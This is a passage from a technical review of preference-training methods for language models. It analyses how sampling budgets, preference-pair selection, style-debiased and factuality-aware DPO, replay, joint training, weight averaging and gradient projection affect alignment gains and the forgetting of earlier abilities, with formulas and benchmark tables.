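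These findings are partly compatible, because the studies tested different numbers of answers per prompt. Song and colleagues went from two to four, while Hou and colleagues started their reward-model comparison at five. The first few extra answers probably help a lot, because they make it much easier to find a good answer and a clear contrast. After that, new prompts probably help more than further answers. But the studies differ in their methods and tasks, so the exact number of answers at which this happens is uncertain.

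There is a mathematical reason to expect diminishing returns. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between the RLHF objective measured on a sample and its true value. With $n$ prompts and $K$ answers per prompt, the part of the error due to sampling is at most

$$C\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}}\right)$$

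where $C$ depends on the range of the rewards, the KL penalty and the required confidence. Raising $K$ shrinks only the second term. Going from one answer per prompt to infinitely many would halve the bound, and so would using four times as many prompts. If the total number of answers $T = nK$ is fixed, the bound becomes $C(\sqrt{K}+1)/\sqrt{T}$. It is 1.5 times as large with four answers per prompt as with one, and 2.5 times as large with 16.

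The balance shifts if prompts are expensive. Suppose a new prompt costs $\rho$ times as much as a new answer, so a budget of $B$ answers pays for $n = B/(\rho+K)$ prompts. Substituting this into the bound and setting the derivative with respect to $K$ to zero gives

$$K = \rho^{2/3}$$

Tang and colleagues find that the best number of answers per prompt grows as the same two-thirds power of the ratio between the resources needed to process a prompt and those needed to generate an answer. When the two are equal, one answer per prompt is best. When a prompt takes eight times the resources of an answer, four answers are best. Reading a prompt usually takes a computer much less computation than writing an answer, which favours more prompts. If a medical specialist has to write each prompt, generating many answers to it could be worthwhile.

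*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different purpose, estimating how much models differ. With a fixed total of $T$ answers and $M$ per prompt, the variance of its estimate is

$$\frac{M\,V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}}{T}$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ comes from differences between prompts and $V_{\text{within}}$ from differences between answers to the same prompt. One answer per prompt is best whenever prompts differ at all. Both formulas are about estimating an average, though. DPO and GRPO learn from contrasts, so they need at least two answers to a prompt, and neither formula accounts for the benefit of finding a better answer among several.

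The number of prompts also overstates breadth when many are alike. A set of ten thousand varied prompts may be broader than one of twenty thousand near-duplicates. Song and colleagues found that performance rose roughly in line with a measure of prompt diversity based on short word sequences.

### Different numbers of answers for different prompts

BPO generates 16 answers to every selected prompt and decides afterwards which ones were useful. Newer reinforcement learning methods make part of that decision before generating all the answers. In *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026), the model first writes a few answers to each prompt, and the number of correct ones is used to estimate its success rate. The method then divides the rest of the budget among the prompts where further answers are most likely to be useful. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable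 Rewards* (2026) instead predicts the success rate with a statistical model and chooses the number of answers per prompt that minimizes noise in the gradient.

In a simplified case where a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a reward of 0 or 1 has variance $p(1-p)$. To minimize the total variance of the average rewards, the number of answers per problem should be proportional to the standard deviation of its reward. A problem with $p = 0.5$ should then get about 2.3 times as many answers as one with $p = 0.95$. Both methods need a reward that a program can check, so they don't carry over directly to chat, where each early estimate would require a judge.

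### More answers and old knowledge

Hou and colleagues provide some evidence on whether more answers per prompt affect a model's existing knowledge. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model with PPO, using 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers per prompt. Performance on most tasks improved, mainly between one and four answers, then levelled off. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, training with 16 answers per prompt made the model significantly worse.

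MMLU scores showed no consistent trend overall, but with the larger of two reward models they declined as the number of answers per prompt grew. The score was 71.4 before training, and after PPO with 16 answers per prompt it was 71.1 with the 9-billion-parameter reward model and 69.4 with the 32-billion-parameter one. Each update used 16 times as many answers as in the single-answer runs, and the reward rose faster, so the decline may reflect further optimization of the reward. GRPO with the same 32-billion-parameter reward model and 16 answers left MMLU at 71.4, so a large number of answers does not by itself cause the decline.

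## Which preference pairs damage or update knowledge

Two equal-sized sets of preference pairs from the same dataset can do very different amounts of damage. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues looked for properties of a pair that predict this damage. They used the result to build BALIGN, a selection method that scores every pair for risk and keeps only the safest for training. Developers can also use preference pairs to change a model's answers, but this training can suppress correct answers along with false ones.

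### Three risk scores

BALIGN scores each pair on the reference model's existing preference, the difference in length between the two answers, and the overlap in wording with general data.

The existing preference is the gap between the answers' average log-probabilities per token under the reference model:

$$d = a(y_w) - a(y_l), \qquad a(y) = \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

The risk score $s_{\text{pref}}$ is $(1-\alpha)\,d$ when $d$ is positive and $\alpha\,|d|$ when it is negative. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, $\alpha$ is 0.25, so a pair with $d = 0.4$, which the model already ranks correctly, scores 0.3, while a pair with $d = -0.4$ scores 0.1.

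Kim and colleagues argue from the DPO gradient that if the model already prefers the chosen answer, training on the pair changes the model's parameters but teaches it little. If the model strongly prefers the rejected answer, they argue, training has to make large changes to overturn something it learned earlier. The first claim fits DPO well. The loss measures only changes from the reference model, so every pair starts with the same weight of 0.5 in the gradient, even if the model already ranks it correctly. The second claim is less convincing, because DPO can reach a low loss on a pair without reversing the model's ranking.

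The length score $s_{\text{len}}$ has the same form, with the difference in tokens, $|y_w| - |y_l|$, in place of $d$. For Llama it treats longer and shorter chosen answers alike. To see why length might matter, let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be the average log-ratio per token of each answer, $\bar r$ the mean of the two, and $\bar n$ the mean length. The gap $g$ that DPO widens is then

$$g = \bar r\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big) + (r_w - r_l)\,\bar n$$

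Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training makes every token in both about 5% more probable. Each token's log-ratio is then about 0.05, so $g = 0.05 \times 200 = 10$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the reward margin is 1.0, even though the model has learned nothing about which answer is better.

The overlap score $s_{\text{sim}}$ compares the prompt and chosen answer with samples from general benchmarks using TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives rare words more weight. Kim and colleagues expect pairs with unfamiliar wording to change parts of the model that general tasks use less.

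BALIGN rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 over the dataset, adds them up, and keeps the pairs with the lowest totals:

$$s = \tilde s_{\text{pref}} + \tilde s_{\text{len}} + \lambda\, \tilde s_{\text{sim}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 for Llama and 2 for Qwen. The rescaling depends on the dataset's extremes, so one pair with a very large length difference can push all the other length scores towards zero.

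To test each score separately, Kim and colleagues sorted HH-RLHF by that score, split the dataset into five equal buckets and trained Llama on each bucket. Each table cell gives forgetting, then alignment gain, in points. Forgetting is the drop in average score on MMLU, IFEval, ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval.

| Bucket | Existing preference | Length difference | Word overlap |
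|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08, 3.33 | 0.38, 3.20 | 0.95, 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37, 3.46 | 0.82, 2.95 | 1.43, 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52, 4.02 | 1.77, 2.26 | 0.73, 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84, 3.33 | 1.35, 3.20 | 0.84, 2.61 |
| Highest risk | 3.48, 1.75 | 2.19, 3.12 | 0.85, 1.67 |

This is the study's best evidence that the kind of pair matters, because every bucket holds the same amount of data. Existing preference has the clearest link to forgetting, but most of the effect comes from the riskiest fifth, which the model also learned least from. Given how the score weights the two directions, that fifth probably consists mostly of pairs the model already ranked correctly. The rejected answers in those pairs are already improbable, and lowering their probability further may cause the squeezing effect described earlier.

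Word overlap predicted the gain but did not predict forgetting at all, so the argument about separate parts of the model does not explain forgetting, even if the score is useful for other reasons. Small differences in the table mean little, because HumanEval has only 164 problems and one problem changes the five-benchmark average by 0.12 points.

### Better pairs or fewer pairs

The main experiment compared BALIGN with training on all the pairs, on a random 5%, and on the 5% that other selection methods chose. One of these methods, Selective DPO, keeps the pairs that are easiest to learn, as *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends. Another, BeeS, from *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), keeps the pairs in which the chosen answer is most clearly better. Each cell again shows forgetting first, then gain.

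| Training pairs | Llama, helpful | Llama, harmless | Qwen2.5, helpful | Qwen2.5, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.35, 3.76 | 5.42, 8.67 | 2.31, 3.33 | 1.49, 8.06 |
| Random 5% | 2.09, 3.16 | 1.08, 7.00 | 1.13, 1.92 | 0.70, 3.46 |
| BALIGN, 5% | 0.86, 4.61 | 0.93, 10.82 | 0.38, 3.39 | 0.13, 8.37 |
| BeeS, 5% | 3.54, 4.36 | 3.00, 9.37 | 1.24, 2.86 | 1.13, 6.52 |
| Selective DPO, 5% | 5.18, 5.64 | 5.41, 10.53 | 2.19, 3.37 | 3.42, 8.91 |

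For Llama on harmlessness, BALIGN reduced forgetting by 4.49 points compared with training on all the data. Training on a random 5% of the data reduced it by 4.34 points, so 97% of the improvement came from using less data. In the other three columns, the random sample accounts for 58 to 73% of the improvement. Selection had a larger effect on the gain, which rose from 7.00 to 10.82 points for Llama on harmlessness and from 3.46 to 8.37 for Qwen.

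Training on fewer pairs doesn't guarantee retention, however. Selective DPO used the same 5% budget but caused as much forgetting on Llama as training on the full dataset did. Poorly chosen pairs can therefore cancel the whole benefit of a short run, while choosing them well adds a smaller benefit.

Most developers may also see less damage from using all the data than Kim and colleagues did. Kim and colleagues updated all the weights at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, about ten times the usual value for DPO on models of this size. Three passes over all the harmlessness pairs make about 1,000 updates at that rate, compared with about 50 for three passes over 5% of them.

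Little of the difference is in factual knowledge. Training on the harmlessness data lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.8 to 65.7 with all the pairs, to 67.7 with the random sample and to 68.0 with BALIGN. GSM8K and IFEval scores fell more. Qwen's MMLU score barely changed under any method, and on the helpfulness data it was slightly lower with BALIGN (72.9) than with all the pairs (73.0).

The gains also call for caution because no one judged the models' own answers. Alignment here is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher total probability than the rejected one. A total over tokens favours short answers, and a model can rank two stored answers correctly and still write something worse than either. Before training, Llama ranked only 45% of the harmlessness pairs correctly, but this does not mean that more than half of its own replies were harmful.

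BALIGN takes little computation. It runs each answer through the reference model once, which takes 2 units per pair by the earlier count, compared with 24 for three passes of ordinary DPO. DPO needs the same log-probabilities, so a developer can reuse them for the pairs that remain. BeeS takes about 3.5 units per pair for an 8-billion-parameter target model, because it trains a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pairs and then scores every pair with that model and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Selective DPO trains six extra models, each on half the data, which adds 24 units per pair before the main run if each model is trained for one pass.

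### Hard pairs or clear pairs

Researchers who select pairs for better chat, with no regard to forgetting, disagree about which ones to keep.

Gao and colleagues measure difficulty by training a model on half of the dataset and computing its DPO loss on the other half, counting pairs with a high loss as hard. Dropping the hardest half of UltraFeedback raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.5% to 25.3%, or from 18.2% to 24.9% after a correction for length. Swapping the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help, which suggests that hard pairs aren't simply mislabeled. Larger models could use more of the hard pairs. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for one with 14 billion.

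Deng and colleagues also avoid doubtful pairs, but look for agreement between two sources. One is an outside reward model, and the other is the reward margin of a small model after a short DPO run. They convert each margin to a probability $p_i$ that the label is right and combine the probabilities:

$$P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}$$

Two sources that each score a pair at 0.9 give a combined score of 0.99, while scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.69, so one disagreeing source moves a pair well down the ranking. Llama-3-8B won 19.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on the top 10% of UltraFeedback, against 15.3% when trained on the full set. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) gives some theoretical support, showing that DPO converges faster on pairs with large, consistent margins.

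In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) instead keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest margin under an already aligned model, arguing that small margins give the largest gradients. On four datasets, training on these pairs matched or beat training on all pairs on AlpacaEval 2, with length-corrected win rates of 20.6% against 18.1% in the best case and 18.41% against 18.44% in the worst.

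Their argument has a gap because the margins come from a different model, while all pairs start with equal weight in the model about to be trained. The method also ranks the most negative margins first, although the argument assumes that margins are zero or higher. Deng and colleagues tested these pairs directly and found them harmful. Training on the 2,000 pairs with the most negative margins gave a win rate of 37% on UltraFeedback, compared with 83% for 2,000 random pairs.

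The studies may conflict partly because they computed the margins with different models. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve, and that a wide contrast between chosen and rejected answers helps mainly because it tends to bring chosen answers of higher quality. If so, a rule based on margins works only as far as margins track that quality, which may explain more of the conflict.

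BALIGN favors small values of $d$, which is compatible with the case for large margins because $d$ describes the model before any preference training. A pair can satisfy both rules if its two answers are equally natural for the starting model but get very different scores from a reward model.

None of these three selection studies was designed to measure forgetting. Kim and colleagues' comparison suggests that choosing easy or clear pairs can increase forgetting, possibly because differences in length and style are the easiest to learn. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer answers. But they recommend keeping about half of UltraFeedback, and Deng and colleagues usually keep 10%, so a test that kept only 5% did not use either method at its intended setting.

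### When the rejected answer is correct

Some developers want preference training to change a model's answers to factual questions. A natural way to do this is to use a correct reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. This works if the model is usually wrong. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) examines what happens if the model already knows much of the material.

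The experiment began with continued pretraining, in which a model trains on plain text about new material. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about 265 articles and stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. Its accuracy on questions about the articles and stories, answered without access to them, rose from 41.2% to 56.2%. The next stage used 52,582 preference pairs about the same texts. In about two thirds of these pairs, the rejected answer was also correct and differed mainly in style. The rejected answer was longer than the chosen one in at least 98% of pairs. DPO on such data makes the model less likely to produce correct statements and teaches it to be brief.

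Style-debiased DPO (SD-DPO) uses a judge model, GPT-5 mini, to sort the pairs. If the rejected answer is wrong, the pair trains as usual. If it is right, the pair trains in reverse, with a weight $w$ that depends on the share $p$ of wrong rejected answers:

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -\log\sigma(\beta g) & \text{if the rejected answer is wrong} \\ -\,w\,\log\sigma(-\beta g) & \text{if it is correct} \end{cases} \qquad w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

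Suppose 100 of 300 pairs have a wrong rejected answer. Then $p = 1/3$ and $w = 1/2$. The 100 ordinary pairs push towards the style of the chosen answers with a total strength of 100, and the 200 reversed pairs push away from it with a strength of $200 \times 1/2 = 100$. The two cancel, and the factual difference in the ordinary pairs remains. Without the reversed pairs, nothing would offset the ordinary pairs' push towards that style.

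The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if style differs in the same way in every pair. Reversed pairs also make the reference answer less probable, even though it is correct. An extra penalty keeps the model's own correct answer from becoming less probable than before, but nothing similar protects the reference answer. In early runs, the reversal taught the model not to end its replies because all the reference answers ended the same way. Yamamoto and Kawahara therefore had to leave the end-of-text token out of the loss.

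The table gives accuracy on QuALITY at each method's best checkpoint. SamPO is a variant of DPO that removes the effect of length by counting the same number of tokens from each answer.

| Training after continued pretraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.21 |
| DPO, original learning rate | 52.77 |
| DPO, best of nine settings | 56.79 |
| IPO | 55.68 |
| KTO | 56.05 |
| SamPO | 57.32 |
| SD-DPO | 59.17 |

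No ordinary loss clearly beat the starting model. SamPO's small gain suggests that length was part of the problem. Discarding the pairs whose rejected answer was correct didn't solve the problem, since DPO on the remaining pairs reached 56.13% at SD-DPO's learning rate.

Most of SD-DPO's gain disappears by the end of training. Over three seeds, it averaged 58.6% halfway through the data but 56.8% at the end, only 0.6 points above the starting model. To keep the larger gain, a developer would need a reliable way to decide when to stop training.

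Reaching 59.17% would take about 409 million more tokens of this kind of continued pretraining, according to its scaling curve, while SD-DPO used 10.9 million. This comparison rests on one point of the curve and omits a lot of work on both sides. For SD-DPO, GPT-5 mini had to process up to 15,000 characters of source text for each pair, perhaps 200 million tokens in all. More pretraining would also need another model to generate the extra text.

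The preference stage did little harm to general abilities. The average over six benchmarks fell from 65.8% to 59.5% during continued pretraining, then to 58.7% after SD-DPO. Most of the decline came from GSM8K, which dropped from 75.6% to 53.1% before SD-DPO began. About half of the data in the preference stage was general replay data, and Yamamoto and Kawahara did not measure how much it helped.

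Their other test, AToKE, covers facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer played for in a given year. A model has to learn the new fact and still give the old one when asked about the earlier period. The table shows overall accuracy.

| Base model | Rejected answers that were correct | Continued pretraining | Then DPO | Then SD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
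| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 27% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

Ordinary DPO did severe damage when most rejected answers were correct and almost none when few were, as the explanation predicts. The training data included both the old and the new facts, so the test measures whether a model gives the right fact for the period, not whether it retains an old fact without seeing it again in training.

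### Preference training for factual accuracy

Labels can also reward false statements, because people and judge models may choose the more fluent or confident answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary DPO on general preference data raised the rate of false statements in five of seven models. For Qwen2-7B, the rate rose from 18.2% to 23.8% of replies.

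Their method, F-DPO, labels every answer true or false. If the chosen answer is false and the rejected one true, it swaps them. For every pair with one true and one false answer, it also demands a wider gap:

$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(g - \lambda)\big)$$

With $\lambda = 100$ and $\beta = 0.1$, such a pair keeps almost its full weight in the gradient until $g$ approaches 100, whereas under ordinary DPO the weight is near zero by $g = 50$. F-DPO therefore pushes the model much further from its starting point on these pairs, which could increase forgetting.

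F-DPO cut Qwen3-8B's rate of false statements from 42.4% to 8.4%. Swapping alone reduced it to 28.0%, and the wider gap alone to 15.0%. F-DPO beat ordinary DPO on all seven models, but Gemma-2-2B's rate still rose from 9.8% before training to 11.6%. GPT-4o mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the models may partly have learned to match its judgments. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which don't depend on GPT-4o mini's grading, Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0% before training, 47.2% after DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

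A model can also avoid false statements by saying less. Chaduvula and colleagues describe their models' replies as more cautious and concise. If 20 facts are relevant to a question, an answer with ten claims, nine of them true, has 90% precision and covers 45% of the facts, while an answer with only two claims, both true, has 100% precision but covers 10%. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore rewards both precision and coverage. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) lets the user set the required level of accuracy and trains the model to say as much as it can at that level. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains models to state their confidence in each claim. It keeps this separate from training for accuracy because the two interfered when combined.

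### Storing a fact and eliciting it

Yamamoto and Kawahara interpret their results by splitting accuracy into two factors:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stored})$$

The proposed explanation is that continued pretraining stores facts and SD-DPO makes them easier to elicit. If a model has stored 80% of the facts and produces 70% of those when asked, it answers 56% of questions correctly. Producing 74% of the stored facts would raise that to about 59% with no new knowledge. DPO used the same reference answers and brought no gain, so exposure to those answers can't fully explain the improvement from SD-DPO.

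The models' replies offer some support for this. After continued pretraining, the model skipped its reasoning and its replies averaged 28 words, which ordinary DPO cut to 15. With SD-DPO, replies averaged 200 words, and the model recalled the story before answering. The SD-DPO model was reliably right on 443 questions that the other two models reliably got wrong, and the passage it recalled usually contained the answer. It was reliably wrong on 303 questions that the other two reliably got right, typically giving a coherent but false version of the story.

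The longer replies also show that the style signal did not stay cancelled. The gain may come largely from the model returning to reasoning before it answers. That would still be better elicitation, but a different prompt might achieve it without preference training.

The theoretical argument that stored knowledge survives is weak. Yamamoto and Kawahara bound the change in stored knowledge by the KL divergence from the reference model, but they assume that this knowledge depends only on the model's output probabilities. That assumption excludes the most important case, a hidden fact that remains in the weights without showing in the outputs.

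Facts also appear to interfere with one another. On dated questions about new facts, SD-DPO made Qwen3-8B lose 1,001 correct answers and gain 725. The model gave the answer to a different case in 72% of the losses and the old fact for the same case in only 5%. The training may have overwritten the lost facts, or it may only have made the model more likely to confuse them.

The preference pairs covered the same texts as the test questions, so SD-DPO may have taught the model some new facts as well as eliciting ones it already knew. Researchers could separate these effects by leaving half of the articles out of the preference stage and testing the model on that half, much as Zheng and colleagues did with their invented biographies. Any improvement on the omitted articles would have to come from facts stored during continued pretraining.

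## Protecting old abilities with replay, averaging and constrained updates

Choosing preference pairs carefully reduces the damage to old abilities, but it adds no information about what else the model knows. Other remedies provide that information through old training data, the old weights, or gradients that show which changes to avoid. These remedies need very different amounts of resources, and most also undo part of the preference training.

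### Replay

Replay means mixing earlier or general training data into a later stage. Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT by adding a third term to the RLHF objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a passage of pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Unlike the KL penalty, this term also acts outside the preference prompts, because it keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text on any subject in the sample. The method doubles training time and requires the pretraining data, which the makers of most open-weight models keep private.

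Even when the pretraining data are available, replay covers only a small fraction of them. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) used OpenLLaMA-3B partly because its pretraining data are public. They replayed up to four times as much text as the RLHF stage used, but this was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. Replay did worse than averaging the old and new weights on two of three benchmarks. A sample of that size can contain many examples of a broad skill such as translation, but it is unlikely to include any given rare fact. If a fact appears in ten documents, a random 0.01% of the documents has about a 0.1% chance of including any of them.

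Developers without pretraining data can replay general instruction or preference data instead. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on 10,000 safety examples. Its score on StrongREJECT, a test of refusing harmful requests, rose from 56.6 to 97.7, but its IFEval score for instruction following fell from 67.3 to 41.2. When they mixed in 10,000 general examples from UltraFeedback, the IFEval score recovered to 64.5, but the StrongREJECT score fell to 57.3, which erased nearly all of the safety gain.

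The high proportion of general examples may be the cause. In the SFT runs, they raised the number of training tokens from 4.0 million to 25.2 million, so 84% of the text was unrelated to safety. A smaller share might have preserved more of the safety training.

General data can also cause forgetting. *CapTrack* (2026) compared post-training on legal data with post-training on an equal amount of general data from the Tulu 3 collection, and found no consistent advantage for the general data. The general data slightly lowered instruction following and improved adherence to output formats. The experiment replaced the legal data instead of mixing the two, so it doesn't test replay directly, but it suggests that the label "general" is a poor guide to which abilities a dataset will protect.

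### Training on both objectives together

The usual order of SFT followed by DPO has a similar weakness. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that each stage minimizes only its own loss, so the model gradually loses during DPO what it learned during SFT. They argue that DPO's regularization toward the reference model can't prevent this, because the preference prompts come from a different distribution than the SFT data.

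Running SFT and then preference training can leave a higher average loss than training on both objectives together, even in a model with a single weight $\theta$. Let the SFT loss be $\theta^2$ and the preference loss $(\theta-1)^2$. SFT moves the weight to 0, and preference training then moves it to 1, where the average of the two losses is 0.5. Minimizing the average directly gives $\theta = 0.5$ and an average loss of 0.25. Training longer in the second stage doesn't help, since it only brings the weight closer to 1.

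Fernando and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified language model. On some datasets, sequential training stays a fixed distance from the best compromise, however long it runs and however the developer weights the two losses. The proof doesn't show that such datasets are typical, and a large model may often be able to fit both objectives. It formally covers only DPO followed by SFT, as when someone fine-tunes an already aligned model, but the reasoning also applies to the reverse order.

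An obvious way to protect old abilities is to minimize a weighted sum of the DPO and SFT losses, $\lambda f_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{SFT}}$. Each step then processes both kinds of data, which raised the running time by more than 50% over sequential training. Some of that extra time is probably useful, because the model learns from more data in each step.

Their ALRIGHT method needs less computation. At each step, it makes an ordinary DPO update with probability $\lambda$ and an ordinary SFT update otherwise. On average this gives the same update as the weighted sum, and they prove that the distance from the best compromise shrinks towards zero. A variant, MAXRIGHT, updates whichever objective is further from its own best value after weighting. It needs estimates of both best values, which take a separate run for each objective.

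The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, trained with LoRA. Each cell gives MMLU accuracy, then how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answers to those in the HH-RLHF test set. For sequential training, the columns give the share of training passes spent on DPO.

| Method | 25% DPO | 50% DPO | 75% DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73.18, 57.19 | 72.80, 65.62 | 72.68, 59.38 |
| Weighted sum | 73.45, 81.88 | 73.40, 84.22 | 72.29, 88.42 |
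| ALRIGHT | 74.66, 88.28 | 72.65, 85.78 | 75.50, 87.34 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.35, 86.56 | 73.42, 86.09 | 74.24, 83.75 |

Joint training raised the win rate by about 20 to 30 points. GPT-4 wrote the SFT answers and a GPT-4 model judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect a bias toward GPT-4's style, but the gap is large.

The effect on knowledge is much less clear. Fernando and colleagues describe their methods as consistently better on MMLU, yet each scored below sequential training at one of the three settings, and the scores follow no pattern as $\lambda$ changes. This isn't surprising, because joint training protects what the SFT data teach, and neither loss covers pretraining knowledge that is missing from both datasets.

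### Averaging the old and new weights

Weight averaging needs no old data and no further training. Lin and colleagues first measured the trade-off it is meant to improve, between gaining reward and keeping old abilities. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations, then ran repeated rounds in which the model wrote several answers to each prompt and trained on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension declined steadily, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

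They then combined the weights from before this stage, $\theta_0$, with the weights after it, $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

If a weight was 0.40 before RLHF and 0.60 after it, averaging with $\alpha = 0.7$ gives $0.3 \times 0.40 + 0.7 \times 0.60 = 0.54$. Every weight in the model is averaged the same way. A developer can try a dozen values of $\alpha$ after a single training run, whereas trying a new KL coefficient requires a new run.

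Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on weight changes, LoRA and a penalty for departing from the old model's predictions. All of these reduced both forgetting and the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others.

Averaging may help partly because it keeps the model closer to its old weights. If the old model is close to its best on the old tasks, the damage to them grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, while the reward at first grows roughly in proportion to the distance. Moving half as far would then keep about half of the gain and do about a quarter of the damage. But this would favor early stopping just as much. Lin and colleagues use a simplified classifier to offer another explanation, in which the old and new models rely on partly different features and their average can use both sets. This helps most in layers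 where the old and new tasks need similar features. Consistent with this, averaging only the lower layers improved both the reward and the scores on old tasks.

Different layers gave quite different trade-offs, so they also developed a version with a separate ratio for each part of the network. It searches for the ratios that give the highest reward while holding the overall alignment tax steady. With ratios of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 for three parts, the weight in the example would end at 0.48, 0.54 or 0.60, depending on which part it was in. They report that this consistently improved the trade-off, and that the result also held for Mistral-7B.

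Sun and colleagues later tested plain averaging on a Llama model trained on safety data with both SFT and DPO. The averaged model kept 62% of the gain on StrongREJECT and recovered 78% of the loss on IFEval. This is better than a proportional trade, but it still gave up 38% of the safety gain.

Harmon and colleagues had much less success when they averaged released models with their base versions. Mixing in even a small share of the base weights made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B worse and severely damaged OpenThinker3-7B. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but still showed moderate forgetting. They conclude that merging does not yet reliably reduce forgetting. They suggest this may be because they merged only two checkpoints, while earlier work often merged eight or more, or because their checkpoints were unusually far apart.

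The distance between the models seems the likelier cause, since Lin and colleagues also merged only two. A network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, so averaging two good models can produce a bad one, and the risk grows with the distance between their weights. Further pretraining on code, or reasoning training on a large dataset, presumably moves the weights much further than a short preference stage. The failures are therefore stronger evidence against averaging after long training than against averaging after DPO.

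### Projecting gradients

Gradient projection works during training, by removing from each update the part that would change old abilities. In the method of Sun and colleagues, OGPSA, the developer picks a small set of examples for each ability to be protected. They used 200 examples on helpfulness and 200 on truthfulness. The method computes the gradient of the model's loss on each set and turns these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors, which form the columns of a matrix $U$. It then replaces each training gradient $g$ with

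$$\tilde g = g - U\,(U^\top g)$$

Take a model with two weights, where the gradient of the old loss is $u = (0.6,\, 0.8)$ and the gradient of the safety loss is $g = (1,\, -2)$. Their inner product is $0.6 - 1.6 = -1$, so the two objectives conflict. At a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary step lowers the safety loss by about 0.5 and raises the old loss by about 0.1. Projection gives

$$\tilde g = (1,\,-2) + 1 \times (0.6,\,0.8) = (1.6,\,-1.2)$$

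which is perpendicular to $u$. A step along it lowers the safety loss by about 0.4 and leaves the old loss unchanged, to a first approximation. Among all steps of a given length with this property, it lowers the safety loss fastest.

The formula removes the overlap even when the inner product is positive, meaning the safety step would have improved the old ability. Projecting only when the gradients conflict would keep this benefit.

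The next table compares the remedies on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO on the safety data. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

| Training | StrongREJECT | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.59 | 67.28 | 71.07 | 1.90 |
| DPO | 97.66 | 41.22 | 66.21 | 0.25 |
| DPO, averaged weights | 73.22 | 63.36 | 70.36 | 1.27 |
| DPO with LoRA | 87.35 | 58.99 | 69.64 | 0.62 |
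| DPO with replay | 57.28 | 64.51 | 71.36 | 2.59 |
| DPO with projection | 85.89 | 63.77 | 71.57 | 3.05 |

Projection retained old abilities about as well as replay and kept far more of the safety training, though its StrongREJECT score still fell by about 12 points. LoRA did reasonably well in this comparison, but in the two-stage pipeline it lowered IFEval to 16.8, compared with 43.3 when training all the weights.

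Sun and colleagues report the average percentage change in score over ten benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B after SFT and DPO, projection raised this average from 34.0% to 42.7%. About 7.5 points of that gain come from SimpleQA, where accuracy was 0.53% without projection and 3.03% with it. This small difference has a large effect on the average because the starting score was only 3.33%. On MMLU, the projected model did slightly worse, at 70.6 against 72.1. The benefit is narrower than the average suggests, although SimpleQA is the closest of the ten benchmarks to a test of plain factual recall.

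Projection protects only the abilities that the reference examples represent. In DPO runs on Qwen, the SimpleQA score was 1.57 without projection, 1.94 with helpfulness examples alone and 3.17 with truthfulness examples alone. The projection directions also go out of date. When Sun and colleagues computed them only once, the SimpleQA score was 1.50, but recomputing them every five steps raised it to 3.35.

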